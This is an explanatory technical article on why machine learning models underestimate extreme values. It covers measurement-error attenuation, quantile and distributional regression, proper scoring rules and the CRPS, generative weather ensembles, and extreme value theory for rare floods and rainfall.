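Rain gauges, satellites and medical tests all have measurement error, but most models treat their readings as exact. In *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, Ting (2025) works out the consequences for models that astronomers train to estimate a star's properties from its spectrum (its brightness at each wavelength).

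Suppose the true relationship is y = βx, with both measured as departures from their averages. The model sees only a reading, x + e, where e is a random error unrelated to x or y. Call the standard deviation of x the signal and the standard deviation of e the noise. Squared-error training sets the model's slope to the covariance of reading and outcome divided by the variance of the reading. The errors don't vary with the outcome, so the covariance is still β × signal². The variance of the reading, however, grows to signal² + noise². The model therefore learns:

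β × signal² / (signal² + noise²) = β × 1 / (1 + (noise/signal)²)

The fraction multiplying β is the attenuation factor. The errors spread the data points horizontally but not vertically, so the best-fit line is flatter.

| Signal divided by noise | Attenuation factor |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

Errors in the outcomes do not have this effect, because they add scatter around the line without changing the reading's variance or its covariance with the outcome.

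More data does not fix this, because each new case brings its own input error. Over n cases, these errors add about n × noise² to the sum of squared inputs, in the same place that λ occupies in the penalty formula. Noise therefore acts like a penalty that grows in proportion to the number of cases. In Ting's simulations with five inputs, larger training sets made the estimate more precise, but it still settled at the attenuated value. The effect also appeared when the training cases had perfect labels and covered the whole range evenly, so a shortage of extreme examples was not the cause.

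Extra inputs reduce the compression only if they measure the same underlying quantity, so that their errors partly cancel. Ting found that when each input contributes independently to the outcome, the factor stays the same however many there are. With noise equal to the signal, using four equally good gauges on one river instead of one raises the factor from 0.50 to 0.80. In simulated spectra with a noise level of 10%, the factor was 0.63 with 10 informative wavelengths and 0.85 with 100. Curved relationships compress the range more than straight ones. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, the factor was 0.99 for a straight line, 0.96 for a squared term and about 0.92 for a cubed term.

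Using a more flexible model doesn't solve the problem either. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (Ting, 2026) reports that when a neural network with over 4,000 parameters was trained on the relationship y = 2x, its predictions followed the same attenuation curve as linear regression. Changing the strength of its weight penalty made no difference.

### Is the attenuated prediction wrong?

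Attenuation often isn't a systematic bias in forecasting, although Ting describes it as one. Suppose an upstream gauge shows the ideal river prediction plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.4 m. The ideal predictions have a standard deviation of 0.8 m, so the attenuation factor is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.8. When the gauge shows 5.00 m, the model predicts 4.60 m.

When this gauge shows 5.00 m, the river averages 4.60 m, because very high readings are partly high water and partly gauge error. A prediction of 4.60 m is therefore the correct conditional mean, and the slope of outcomes on predictions is 1. This compression is the unavoidable kind, which only a better gauge can reduce.

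The prediction becomes wrong when the noise changes after training:

| Gauge error in training | Gauge error in use | Model's multiplier | Slope of outcomes on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 0.4 m | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 m | none | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 m | 0.8 m | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| none | 0.4 m | 1.0 | 0.80 |

If the town installs an exact gauge but keeps the old model, the predictions will be too compressed. After a reading of 5.00 m, the river will now average 5.00 m, but the model will still predict 4.60 m.

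Luijken and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated medical data, using models that predict the probability of an illness from one measurement. They trained each model on 2,000 patients and tested it on another 2,000, repeating each scenario 10,000 times. The calibration slope was 1.00 when the random measurement error was the same in both groups, 0.38 when the test measurements were noisier, and 3.11 when they were cleaner. In the cleaner case, the model ranked patients by risk better than before, but its predicted risks were much too close to the average. A developer who checked only the ranking would have seen an improvement.

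A hospital may know before it adopts a model that its measurements will differ from those in the training data. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, propose estimating in advance how much this difference will worsen the predictions. They illustrate this with a model that uses body mass index to predict the six-year risk of type 2 diabetes.

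Attenuation is also an error if the goal is to estimate the true relationship. Suppose a reservoir releases enough water to raise the upstream level by 1 m. The river downstream will rise by 1 m on average, but the model's prediction will rise by only 0.8 m, because the model learned from days when part of each high reading was gauge error, whereas this whole rise is real.

### Recovering the true relationship

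Ting's remedy, LatentNN, treats the true value of each training input as unknown. Alongside the network's weights, it learns an estimate of every true input, starting from the reading. Training minimises the sum over all cases of:

(outcome − network's prediction from the estimated input)² / (outcome noise)² + (reading − estimated input)² / (input noise)²

The second term penalizes moving an input away from its reading, and the penalty is small when the readings are noisy. Training can therefore shift the inputs until the points fit one relationship, which reverses the scatter in the inputs that flattened the line. Statisticians have long done this for straight lines with Deming regression, and McCoy and colleagues apply the same idea to trees. Both they and Ting assume that the size of the input noise is known. In Ting's method, underestimating the noise leads to too little correction, and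 overestimating it can lead to too much.

Ting tested LatentNN on noisy inputs and measured the slope of its predictions against the true values. With one input and noise equal to the signal, the slope was about 0.5 for an ordinary network and about 1 for LatentNN, though results varied more from run to run at that noise level. With three related inputs and the same noise level, LatentNN reached only about 0.7, against 0.2 for the ordinary network. On simulated spectra with 10 or 30 wavelengths, LatentNN's slope was roughly 0.95 or above at every noise level tested.

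These results show that LatentNN can recover the true relationship, but the corrected network predicts less accurately than an uncorrected one if its inputs are still noisy. When noise equals signal and the outcomes are exact, its predictions have twice the average squared error of the attenuated ones. The slope of outcomes on its predictions is 0.5, so the predictions are too spread out, and halving their distance from the average, as attenuation does at this noise level, would minimise the squared error. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 3, the corrected predictions have only 11% more squared error than the attenuated ones.

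The corrected relationship is still useful for forecasting because it lets a developer adapt to a new instrument without retraining. On the river, the true multiplier is 1, and the town should use 1 with an exact gauge, 0.8 with a gauge error of 0.4 m, and 0.5 with an error of 0.8 m. The adjustment is harder to work out for curved relationships and many inputs, and estimating it from past cases recorded with the new instrument may be easier.

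## What can a model be trained to output instead of one number?

The town beside the invented river needed to know the 0.6 m spread around each prediction to work out the chance of a flood. Developers can train a model to output this kind of information directly, as a set of quantiles, the parameters of a distribution, the probability of one event, or an ensemble. All of these keep more of the predictive distribution than a single number does, but they become unreliable in the far tail for different reasons.

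### Quantiles

Quantile regression keeps an ordinary model and changes only its loss. For a quantile level τ (such as 0.9), a prediction q and an outcome y, the pinball loss is:

τ × (y − q) if the outcome is above the prediction

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if the outcome is below it

Raising q by a centimetre reduces the loss by τ for every outcome above q and increases it by 1 − τ for every outcome below. The average loss is lowest where the two effects cancel:

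τ × P(Y > q) = (1 − τ) × P(Y < q)

This holds when P(Y < q) = τ, so q is the τ-quantile. On the morning when the ideal model predicts 5.00 m, the two sides balance at 5.77 m for τ = 0.9, because the outcome has a 10% chance of being above that level and a 90% chance of being below it, and 0.9 × 10% = 0.1 × 90%.

A network can have one output for each of several quantile levels, trained on the sum of their pinball losses. Developers don't have to assume a shape for the distribution, but the model learns nothing about levels they leave out. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) warn in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that a model trained on the 10% to 90% quantiles gives no reliable estimate of the 1st or 99th percentile.

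Adding a 99.9% output doesn't solve this, because there are too few cases to fit it. In 10,000 days of river records (about 27 years), the ideal prediction is within 10 cm of 5.00 m on only about 44 days. The true 99.9% quantile for such a day is 6.85 m, and the river has probably not passed it on any of the 44. A flexible model that learns only from those days minimizes the pinball loss by predicting the highest level among them, typically about 6.3 m. The river exceeds 6.3 m on about 1.6% of such days, or 1 in 60 rather than the intended 1 in 1,000. Recording ten such days above 6.85 m would take more than 6,000 years.

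Engelke and colleagues state that, in general, enough training cases with similar inputs must exceed the target quantile. A more rigid model, such as a straight line, can use data from all the other days, but its estimate then depends on a straight line being the right shape. Another approach is to estimate a moderate quantile and extend it with a tail curve from extreme value theory, as *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression* (2022) does for floods on Swiss rivers.

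### The parameters of a distribution

In distributional regression, the developer picks a family of distributions and the network outputs the parameters for each case. With the normal family there are two outputs, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Training maximises the likelihood, meaning the probability density that the forecasts gave to the actual outcomes. In practice developers minimise its negative logarithm, which for a normal curve (leaving out a constant) is:

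log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The best μ is the conditional mean. If σ is too small, misses make the last term very large, and if σ is too large, the log σ term grows. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best σ² is the average of (y − μ)², the variance around the prediction. For the river, the ideal network outputs μ = 5.00 m and σ = 0.6 m. On real rivers, it can output a smaller σ on settled days and a larger one when a storm is near.

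If σ is the same every day, this loss ranks predictions in the same order as squared error. Squared-error training therefore amounts to assuming a bell curve of constant width. Hunt (2025) argues in *Stop using root-mean-square error as a precipitation target!* that this is a poor assumption for rainfall, which is never negative, often exactly zero and occasionally very heavy.

Hunt proposes the Tweedie family, in which the variance is φμᵖ, where μ is the mean, so the spread grows with the mean. When p is between 1 and 2, the distribution gives zero a positive probability and spreads the rest over positive amounts. Hunt estimated p at 1.18 for five-minute rainfall totals from a gauge in Reading, England, and close to 2 for monthly totals elsewhere, whereas a normal distribution has p = 0. If φ is 4 and p is 1.5, for example, a mean of 1 mm implies a 61% chance of no rain and a standard deviation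 of 2 mm, while a mean of 9 mm implies a 22% chance of no rain and a standard deviation of about 10 mm.

Hunt trained the same networks with squared error and with a Tweedie loss. A model that adds detail to coarse rainfall maps around Beijing caught about 60% of the heaviest 1% of rainfall with the Tweedie loss, up from about 50% with squared error. That measure doesn't count false alarms. In short-range forecasts for Kolkata, the Tweedie loss reduced the average absolute error where it rained by about 2% one step ahead and 16% four steps ahead.

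These networks still output only a mean. Hunt's Tweedie loss is a Bregman function, so an ideal model trained with it would make the same compressed prediction as one trained with squared error. The gains must come from how the loss weights errors while an imperfect model learns from limited data, since a 5 mm miss counts for less when the forecast is 50 mm than when it is 1 mm. To get the chance of heavy rain, a developer would also have to estimate φ and calculate the probability from the full distribution.

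A badly chosen family of distributions can fit ordinary outcomes well and still give very inaccurate probabilities for extreme ones. In the table below, the river's departures from the prediction have the usual standard deviation of 0.6 m but follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal curve. The developer has plenty of data but fits a normal curve by maximum likelihood.

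| River above the prediction by at least | True chance | Chance from the fitted normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| 1.8 m | 0.69% | 0.13% |
| 2.4 m | 0.31% | 0.003% |

At 1.2 m above the prediction, the fitted chance is nearly right, but at 2.4 m it is about 100 times too low. The river would rise that far above the prediction only about three times in 1,000 days of data, so a developer could easily miss the problem.

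### The probability of one event

If a town only needs to know whether the river will pass its flood line, a model can be trained to output the probability that it will. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is −log p if the river floods and −log(1 − p) if it doesn't, where p is the forecast probability. On a day when the true chance of a flood is 29%, the average loss is lowest at p = 0.29.

Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened, and higher is better. On the day with a 29% chance of a flood, an honest forecaster scores 0.29 × 0.29 + 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.59, on average. A forecaster who says a flood is impossible does better, averaging 0.71.

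A proper scoring rule is a score that is best on average when the forecaster states the true distribution. It is strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. Cross-entropy and the Brier score are both strictly proper. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the result (1 for a flood, 0 for none). On the 29% day, a forecast of 29% has an average Brier score of 0.21, and a forecast of no flood has a worse 0.29.

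Training on the event alone requires no assumption about the distribution family, but it discards most of the information in the data. A 5.32 m day, one centimetre below the flood line, counts the same as a 2 m day. Baggio and Muzy compared this approach with fitting a distribution to the levels and calculating the flood probability from it.

In their theoretical model, which matches the invented river, the spread is known and the distribution-based model only has to predict the mean. The distribution-based model learns from every case, while the information available to the direct model shrinks in proportion to the event's frequency, f. For very rare events, the ratio of the squared error in the distribution-based model's probabilities to that in the direct model's is proportional to f × log(1/f). This ratio is about seven times smaller for a 1-in-1,000 event than for a 1-in-100 event.

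Baggio and Muzy then tested both approaches on weather stations in southeastern France, forecasting wind and rain up to six hours ahead. The networks differed only in their output and loss. Each score below is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to a random hour with the event than to a random hour without it, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Event, six hours ahead | Direct probability | Distribution first |
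|---|---|---|
| Wind, 1 hour in 20 | 0.934 | 0.943 |
| Wind, 1 hour in 200 | 0.955 | 0.969 |
| Rain, about 1 hour in 25 | 0.934 | 0.942 |
| Rain, about 1 hour in 250 | 0.872 | 0.941 |

For the rarest rain six hours ahead, the direct model had a worse Brier score than a forecast that always gives the long-run frequency. The direct approach also needs a separate model for each threshold, while a single predicted distribution gives the probabilities for every threshold.

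The result favours predicting the whole distribution when the chosen family of distributions is reasonable. Three families for rainfall gave similar scores, though one was slightly worse. But the highest threshold tested was exceeded in about 1 hour in 500, so an error in the far tail would hardly affect the scores. Baggio and Muzy caution that an unsuitable family could remove the advantage.

### Scoring the whole distribution

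The Brier score judges the forecast at one threshold. Adding it up over all possible thresholds gives the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, as *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast chance that the outcome is at or below z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y was at or below z and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

Take an ensemble of three simulated rivers, at 4, 5 and 6 m, on a day when the real river reaches 6 m:

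| Range of z | Forecast chance of being at or below z | Actual result | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 m | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 |
| 5 to 6 m | 2/3 | 0 | 4/9 |

The gap is zero everywhere else. Both ranges are a metre wide, so the CRPS is 5/9 m, or about 0.56 m. A single forecast of 5 m would score 1 m, because for a single number the CRPS equals the absolute error.

The same score can also be calculated as the average distance from the members to the outcome, minus half the average distance between members (counting each member's zero distance to itself). In the example this is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. Without the subtraction, the best ensemble in training would have every member at the median, so the model would in effect output a single number again.

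### Why CRPS training tends to give narrower forecasts

With enough data and a family that includes the true distribution, training on any strictly proper score leads to that distribution. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) tested this case by drawing 1,000 samples of 500 values from a normal distribution and fitting a normal curve to each, using likelihood and the CRPS. The results were similar, though likelihood gave slightly steadier estimates of the standard deviation.

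When the true distribution is outside the chosen family, training with the two scores leads to different parameters. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, describe it as well known that CRPS training then tends to give narrower distributions than likelihood training. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, trace such differences to how the scores penalize forecasts that are too narrow or too wide. The table gives the penalties for a normal forecast with the right mean but the wrong variance, when the outcome's true standard deviation is 1.

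| Forecast variance | Increase in CRPS | Increase in negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Half the true variance | 0.014 | 0.153 |
| Twice the true variance | 0.020 | 0.097 |

Buchweitz and colleagues prove that the CRPS gives a better score to a forecast that is too narrow than to one that is too wide, for every family in which one parameter stretches the distribution. Likelihood does the opposite for the normal and for most, though not all, of the stretchable families they examined. The choice of score can also change rankings. In a COVID-19 forecasting project and a retail forecasting competition, forecasters with wide distributions generally ranked at least as high under likelihood as under the CRPS, and the reverse held for those with narrow ones.

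In the heavy-tailed river example, fitting the normal curve by likelihood gives the true standard deviation of 0.6 m, while fitting it by CRPS gives about 0.43 m. The CRPS fit is more accurate for ordinary surprises. It puts the chance that the river ends at least 0.6 m above the prediction at 8.3%, against a true 9.1%, while the likelihood fit gives 15.9%. But it puts the chance that the river ends at least 1.2 m above the prediction at 0.28%, when the true chance is 2.0%, so a town relying on it would see such levels about seven times as often as it expected.

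The CRPS is also insensitive to errors in small probabilities. If a forecast gives a level a 0.1% chance of being passed when the true chance is 1%, the average score rises by only 0.009², or 0.00008, for each metre of river level where the gap is that large. The ideal river forecast has an average CRPS of 0.34 m, so the error has almost no effect on training. Some developers therefore give the high thresholds extra weight.

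Wessel and colleagues trained three kinds of model on the CRPS to forecast UK wind speed three days ahead at 124 stations: a simple formula with a chosen distribution family, a neural network that outputs the distribution's parameters, and a generative model with no fixed family. None was calibrated for winds above 12.5 m/s, roughly the top 2.5%. The simple formula looked well calibrated overall, but its tail was too light. Even the generative model was miscalibrated for these winds, so a wrong family can't be the only cause. The experiment doesn't show whether likelihood training would have done better.

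### Ensembles from generative models

Separate distributions for each day or place don't show how the outcomes are related. If the chance of a flood is 10% today and 10% tomorrow, the chance of at least one flood could be anywhere from 10% to 20%, depending on whether floods tend to occur together. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove that such a probability can't be determined from the separate days' distributions, however detailed they are. A forecaster can estimate it from an ensemble of simulated two-day paths by calculating the share of paths that include a flood.

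GenCast produces its paths with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators. The network learned to recover real 12-hour changes in the weather from versions with random noise added, given the two preceding weather states. To forecast each 12-hour change, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in 20 steps, which takes 39 runs of the network. It then adds the change to the current weather. Doing this 30 times produces a 15-day forecast. Paths differ because each uses fresh noise and a slightly different starting weather state.

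The model learns to remove noise by minimising a form of squared error, yet its finished maps are sharp. In the earlier example of a storm that will hit one of two towns, the best prediction in the first steps is the blurred average. As the noise clears, a faint pattern favours one town, and the later steps build a full-strength storm there. Different starting noise can lead to the other town, so about half the ensemble members show the storm in each. Averaging the members restores the blur, and the *GenCast* paper shows that the model's ensemble mean looks much like a map from GraphCast, which was trained on squared error.

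Sharp members also avoid an error in quantities that forecasters calculate from the map, such as wind speed. If the wind is equally likely to be 20 m/s from the east or the west, the average wind is zero, so the speed calculated from that average is also zero, even though the speed is 20 m/s in every member. GraphCast's wind speeds were much too low on average, while GenCast's had minimal bias.

FGN, a later Google DeepMind model, makes each 6-hour step with a single run of the network. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, trained it on the CRPS at each location separately, using two members at a time. They used the "fair" version of the score, which leaves out each member's zero distance to itself. With so few members, those zeros would understate the spread and push the model towards forecasts that are too narrow. For members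 x₁ and x₂ the fair score is:

(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) / 2 − |x₁ − x₂| / 2

This is zero when the outcome is between the two members, and otherwise it is the distance to the nearer one. The model can't keep it at zero by always making one member very high and the other very low, because the noise for each member is drawn independently. A model that spreads its members too widely will often put both far from the outcome on the same side.

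The members differ because FGN feeds 32 random numbers into its normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. Each member gets new numbers at every step, and they affect the whole globe. Alet and colleagues also trained four copies of the model from different starting points, to reflect uncertainty about the model itself. Each copy supplies 14 of the 56 members.

Sharing the noise helps keep the maps coherent. A model that drew separate noise for the two towns could give each the correct 50% chance of the storm, but a quarter of its maps would show two storms and a quarter none. The CRPS at each location would not penalise this. Alet and colleagues suspect that, because the model has only 32 numbers to vary a map of 87 million values, the easiest way for it to do well everywhere is to learn how places vary together. Their tests support this, since FGN beat GenCast's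 CRPS by 6.5% on average for single locations and by 8.7% for averages over regions. The constraint may be slightly too tight, because some maps showed faint honeycomb patterns.

Both models can forecast some very rare weather with about 50 ensemble members, because weather that is rare over the years can be likely on a particular day, and 50 members are enough to tell a 5% chance from a 30% one. For heat that a place exceeds only once in 10,000 cases, GenCast's one-day forecasts were worth 1.9 times as much as those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble to a user who should act once the chance reaches 5%.

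Fifty ensemble members are too few when an event's chance on the day is 1 in 1,000. About 95% of the time, no member shows the event and the forecast chance is zero. The rest of the time, the forecast is at least 2%, or 20 times the true chance. A dam operator who should act at 0.5% would get no useful warning from either forecast. With 10,000 members, about ten would show the event, give or take three. Generating them would take about 7 days of chip time with FGN, at roughly one minute per member, and 56 days with GenCast, at roughly eight minutes per member, though many chips can share the work. The larger ensemble reduces only the counting error. If the model's probability for the event is ten times too low, about one of the 10,000 members will show it.

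## How can a model estimate events larger than any in its data?

Engineers designing a dam need to know the size of a flood that may be larger than any on record. An estimate read directly from the data can't exceed the largest value observed. In *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression*, Pasche and Engelke drew samples of 1,000 values from a known distribution and found that estimates read directly from them were clearly too low for every quantile above 99.9%. The bias disappeared when they used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. This method fits the shape of the tail to values that are high but not exceptional, then extends that shape to larger values.

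### The generalized Pareto distribution

The usual approach starts with a high threshold. If the threshold is 50 mm of rain in a day, a day with 63 mm has an excess of 13 mm, and the analyst discards all the days below 50 mm. As the threshold rises, the distribution of these excesses approaches a single family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution, for almost any distribution the data came from. Velthoen, Dombry and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression*, call this result the Pickands–de Haan–Balkema theorem. Engelke and colleagues compare it to the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values approach a bell curve. The family has the formula:

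chance that an excess is larger than x = (1 + γx/σ)^(−1/γ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, in millimetres here. The shape parameter γ determines how quickly large excesses become rare.

If the tail settles into a fixed form as the threshold rises, raising the threshold further must give the same form. Only generalized Pareto curves have this property. For example, if excesses over 50 mm have shape 0.1 and scale 10 mm, excesses over 70 mm also have shape 0.1, with a scale of 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 12 mm.

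When the shape is negative, the tail has an upper limit. With a scale of 10 mm and a shape of −0.2, that limit is 50 mm above the threshold. When the shape is zero, the formula becomes exp(−x/σ), so with the same scale, each extra 10 mm makes the excess 2.72 times rarer. Bell curves have tails of this kind. When the shape is positive, the tail is heavy, and the chance falls only as a power of the excess. At a shape of 0.3, doubling any very large excess makes it about 10 times rarer. The heavy-tailed river errors in the previous section, from a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, have a shape of 1/3.

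### A 1-in-10,000 day of rain

Turning the formula around gives the level for any chosen rarity. If a share p₀ of days is above the threshold u, the level that a smaller share p of days exceeds is:

level = u + (σ/γ) × [(p₀/p)^γ − 1]

For a shape of zero this becomes u + σ × ln(p₀/p).

Suppose rain exceeds 50 mm on 2% of days, the scale is 10 mm and the shape is 0.1. For the 1-in-1,000 day, p₀/p is 0.02/0.001, or 20. Since 20 to the power 0.1 is 1.349, the level is 50 + (10/0.1) × 0.349, or about 85 mm. The table shows the results for other shapes and rarities.

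| Shape | 1-in-1,000 day | 1-in-10,000 day | 1-in-100,000 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 73 mm | 83 mm | 89 mm |
| 0 | 80 mm | 103 mm | 126 mm |
| 0.1 | 85 mm | 120 mm | 164 mm |
| 0.3 | 99 mm | 180 mm | 343 mm |

The estimates for shape parameters 0 and 0.3 differ by 19 mm for a 1-in-1,000 day, which comes about once in three years. The difference grows to 77 mm for a day that comes once in 27 years and to 217 mm for one that comes once in 274 years.

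Telling these shapes apart takes a lot of data. Ten thousand days of records contain about 200 days above 50 mm. Under maximum likelihood fitting, the standard error of the shape is (1 + γ)/√k, where k is the number of excesses. For a shape of 0.1 and 200 excesses that is 0.08, so an analyst who estimates 0.1 can't rule out −0.05 or 0.25. Together, the uncertainties in the shape and the scale give the estimated level a standard error of about 3 mm for the 1-in-1,000 day, 12 mm for the 1-in-10,000 day and 31 mm for the 1-in-100,000 day.

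### Where to put the threshold

If the tail followed a generalized Pareto curve exactly, the choice of threshold wouldn't change the estimate. In the example with shape 0.1, rain exceeds 70 mm on 0.32% of days. With 70 mm as the threshold and a scale of 12 mm, the formula again gives 120 mm for the 1-in-10,000 day.

Real tails only approach the curve as the threshold rises. A low threshold includes many ordinary days, and if their form differs from that of the far tail, the estimated shape will be wrong however many days there are. A high threshold avoids this but leaves few days to fit. With a threshold of 70 mm, only about 32 days in 10,000 remain, and the standard error of the shape rises from 0.08 to 0.19.

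To choose the threshold, analysts usually refit the curve at many thresholds and look for a range in which the estimated shape stays steady. They can't pick the threshold with the lowest training loss, as they would with other settings, because each threshold selects a different set of days, so the losses aren't comparable.

### Tails that change from day to day

The calculation so far gives one answer for all days. That is enough for designing a drain, but a flood forecaster needs to know how high the river could rise tomorrow, given today's rain. Extreme quantile regression combines the tail formula with a machine learning model, usually in four steps:

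1. Train an ordinary quantile regression model at a moderate level, such as 80%. Its prediction for each day becomes that day's threshold.
2. Keep the days on which the outcome passed its own threshold, and calculate the excesses.
3. Train a second model on these excesses, with the day's inputs, to output a scale and a shape. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the generalized Pareto curve.
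4. For a new day, put the predicted threshold, scale and shape into the formula for the level.

Suppose the first model predicts an 80% quantile of 5 mm for a settled day and 40 mm for a stormy one, and the second model predicts scales of 4 mm and 15 mm, with a shape of 0.1 for both. The 99.9% quantile is then 33 mm on the settled day and 145 mm on the stormy one. The second model is fitted to the fifth of all days that exceed their 80% quantile, whereas only about one day in a thousand exceeds its 99.9% quantile.

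The thresholds for the training days should come from a model that wasn't trained on those days. An overfitted model would put its thresholds too close to the outcomes it was trained on, which would distort the excesses.

Pasche and Engelke used neural networks for both steps and tested them on the river Aare in Bern, Switzerland. The networks forecast the next day's average flow from the previous ten days of flow at Bern and an upstream station, and of rainfall at six weather stations. Pasche and Engelke trained them on 10,349 days from 1930 to 1958, then tested them on 20,697 days from 1958 to 2014 without retraining.

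The test period includes the flood of August 2005, the largest at Bern since records began. Pasche and Engelke used the training period to estimate the 100-year level, the flow that the river should exceed once in a century. The day before the river first exceeded it, the network's forecast probability was about 2.5%, which is 920 times the long-run daily chance of 1 in 36,500. That is high enough for a user who should act at 1%, but the town in the earlier example, which puts up its barriers at 10%, would have done nothing.

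Pasche and Engelke also tried a rule that issues a warning whenever the probability is above about 0.27%, which is 100 times the long-run chance. The river passed the 100-year level in four separate periods during the test years, and the rule gave a warning before each of them. It issued 1.3 warnings a year on average, or about 74 over the whole test, so roughly 70 were false alarms. Four floods are too few to show how reliable the rule would be in future. Over the whole test period, the river passed the predicted quantiles slightly more often than expected, so the predictions were a little too low.

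The Swiss authorities underestimated the 2005 flood and warned too late, partly because forecasters didn't trust the extreme rainfall their weather models predicted. Because the exact official forecasts aren't available, Pasche and Engelke couldn't compare their network with them directly. In simulations, where the true quantiles are known, the network had a lower error than the rival methods. Penalizing its weights made its predictions steadier but biased the highest quantiles, a trade-off that penalties also cause in ordinary regression.

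### Boosting, forests and a blind test

Velthoen and colleagues replaced the second network with gradient boosting. Their method starts with one scale and one shape for all cases, then adds pairs of small decision trees. One tree in each pair adjusts the scale and the other adjusts the shape, and both are fitted to reduce the remaining generalized Pareto loss. They applied the method to daily rainfall in the Netherlands, using the output of physics-based weather models as inputs, and found that the heaviness of the rainfall tail changed with the seasons, which a model with a fixed shape could not have represented.

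Random forests can do the same job by measuring how relevant each past case is. For a new day, the forest weights each training day by how often the two land in the same leaf, and the analyst then fits a tail curve to the weighted data. *Penalized estimation of GEV parameters for extreme quantile regression* (Vidagbandji, Berred and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the largest value in each block of data, such as each year's highest flow. A theorem closely related to the one for excesses gives the family of curves for such maxima. Each block yields only one value, so there are few data points, and maximum likelihood performs poorly on small samples. The paper therefore adds a penalty to the likelihood that improves the estimates when data are scarce and weakens as the data grow.

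A 2023 competition tested several of these methods on data whose true quantiles only the organisers knew. *Modeling Extreme Events* (Buriticá, Hentschel and colleagues, 2024) describes one team's entry. The data were 21,000 simulated weather observations from a fictional planet, each with eight inputs, and about 12% of the observations had missing values. Entrants had to estimate the 99.99% quantile for 100 new cases, a level that only about two of the 21,000 observations should exceed. On held-out data, Pasche and Engelke's network fitted best and boosting came a close second, while a forest and an additive model (a sum of one curve per input) did significantly worse. The network's estimates were then the most accurate in the competition.

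The team was much less successful at estimating how uncertain those estimates were. They refitted the network on resampled data and used the variation among the refits to draw intervals that should have contained the true quantile half the time, but the intervals contained it 30% of the time. One possible reason is that every refit started from the original network's weights and so stayed too similar to it.

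### Averages of heavy-tailed outcomes

Heavy tails also make sample averages misleading. Suppose that one insurance claim in 1,000 costs $1,000,000 and the others cost $100, so the true mean is about $1,100. A sample of 100 claims has a 90% chance of containing no large claim, and then its average is $100, far below the true mean. In the other 10% of samples, the average is at least $10,099. These errors cancel out over many samples.

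Smooth heavy-tailed distributions behave the same way, and the effect grows with the shape parameter γ. For a pure power-law tail, the top fraction p of outcomes contributes a fraction p^(1 − γ) of the mean. With a shape of 0.3, the top 1 in 1,000 outcomes contribute less than 1% of the mean. With a shape of 0.8, they contribute 25%, and a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of these outcomes. If the shape is 1 or more, the mean is infinite.

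War deaths are an extreme case. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) fits a power-law tail to conflicts with more than 10,000 victims and estimates a true mean of 31 million deaths per conflict, against a sample average of 9.1 million. With other cut-offs, the estimated mean was again three to four times the sample average, and about 96% of the conflicts fell below the estimated mean. The book treats the ratio as a rough guide. The fitted tail is so heavy that the mean is finite only because the number of possible deaths is limited.

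The same problem affects models trained on squared error, which learn the conditional mean from their training data. When outcomes have heavy tails, most training sets contain too few of the largest values, so the predictions are usually below the true conditional mean, which already varies less than the outcomes do.

A model can average the ordinary outcomes in the data and calculate the tail's contribution from a fitted curve. For a generalized Pareto tail with scale σ and shape γ, the mean excess is σ/(1 − γ). In the rain example, it is 10 mm for a shape of 0 and 14.3 mm for a shape of 0.3. *A Bias-reduced Estimator for the Mean of a Heavy-tailed Distribution* (2012) uses a related method, based on extrapolated high quantiles, for tails so heavy that the variance is infinite. The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimated shape. With 200 excesses and an estimated shape of 0.8,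 the mean excess is about 3 times the scale if the shape is one standard error lower and about 14 times the scale if it is one standard error higher.

### Generative models and bell-curve noise

Generative models, which turn random noise into simulated outcomes, can also make extremes too rare when the real distribution has a heavy tail. Most start from normally distributed noise. Suppose a network turns one noise value into a rainfall amount, and changing the noise by one standard deviation never changes the rainfall by more than 20 mm. To simulate a day 100 mm above the central amount, the network needs a noise value at least 5 standard deviations out, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws. A day 200 mm above the centre needs 10 standard deviations, which happens about once in 10²³ draws. In a heavy tail with a shape of 0.3, going from 100 to 200 mm above the centre would make the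 event only about 10 times rarer. A network with a steeper response can simulate larger amounts before this problem appears, but for any fixed limit on the steepness, the simulated tail is eventually too light.

*On some theoretical limitations of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) used extreme value theory to prove a result of this kind for one type of image generator. Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, extended it to broad classes of models and, with a further argument, to diffusion models. These proofs concern the far tail and don't give the level at which a particular model starts to fall short. A steep network could match rainfall accurately up to the 1-in-10,000 day. The limitation doesn't matter where the real tail is light or bounded.

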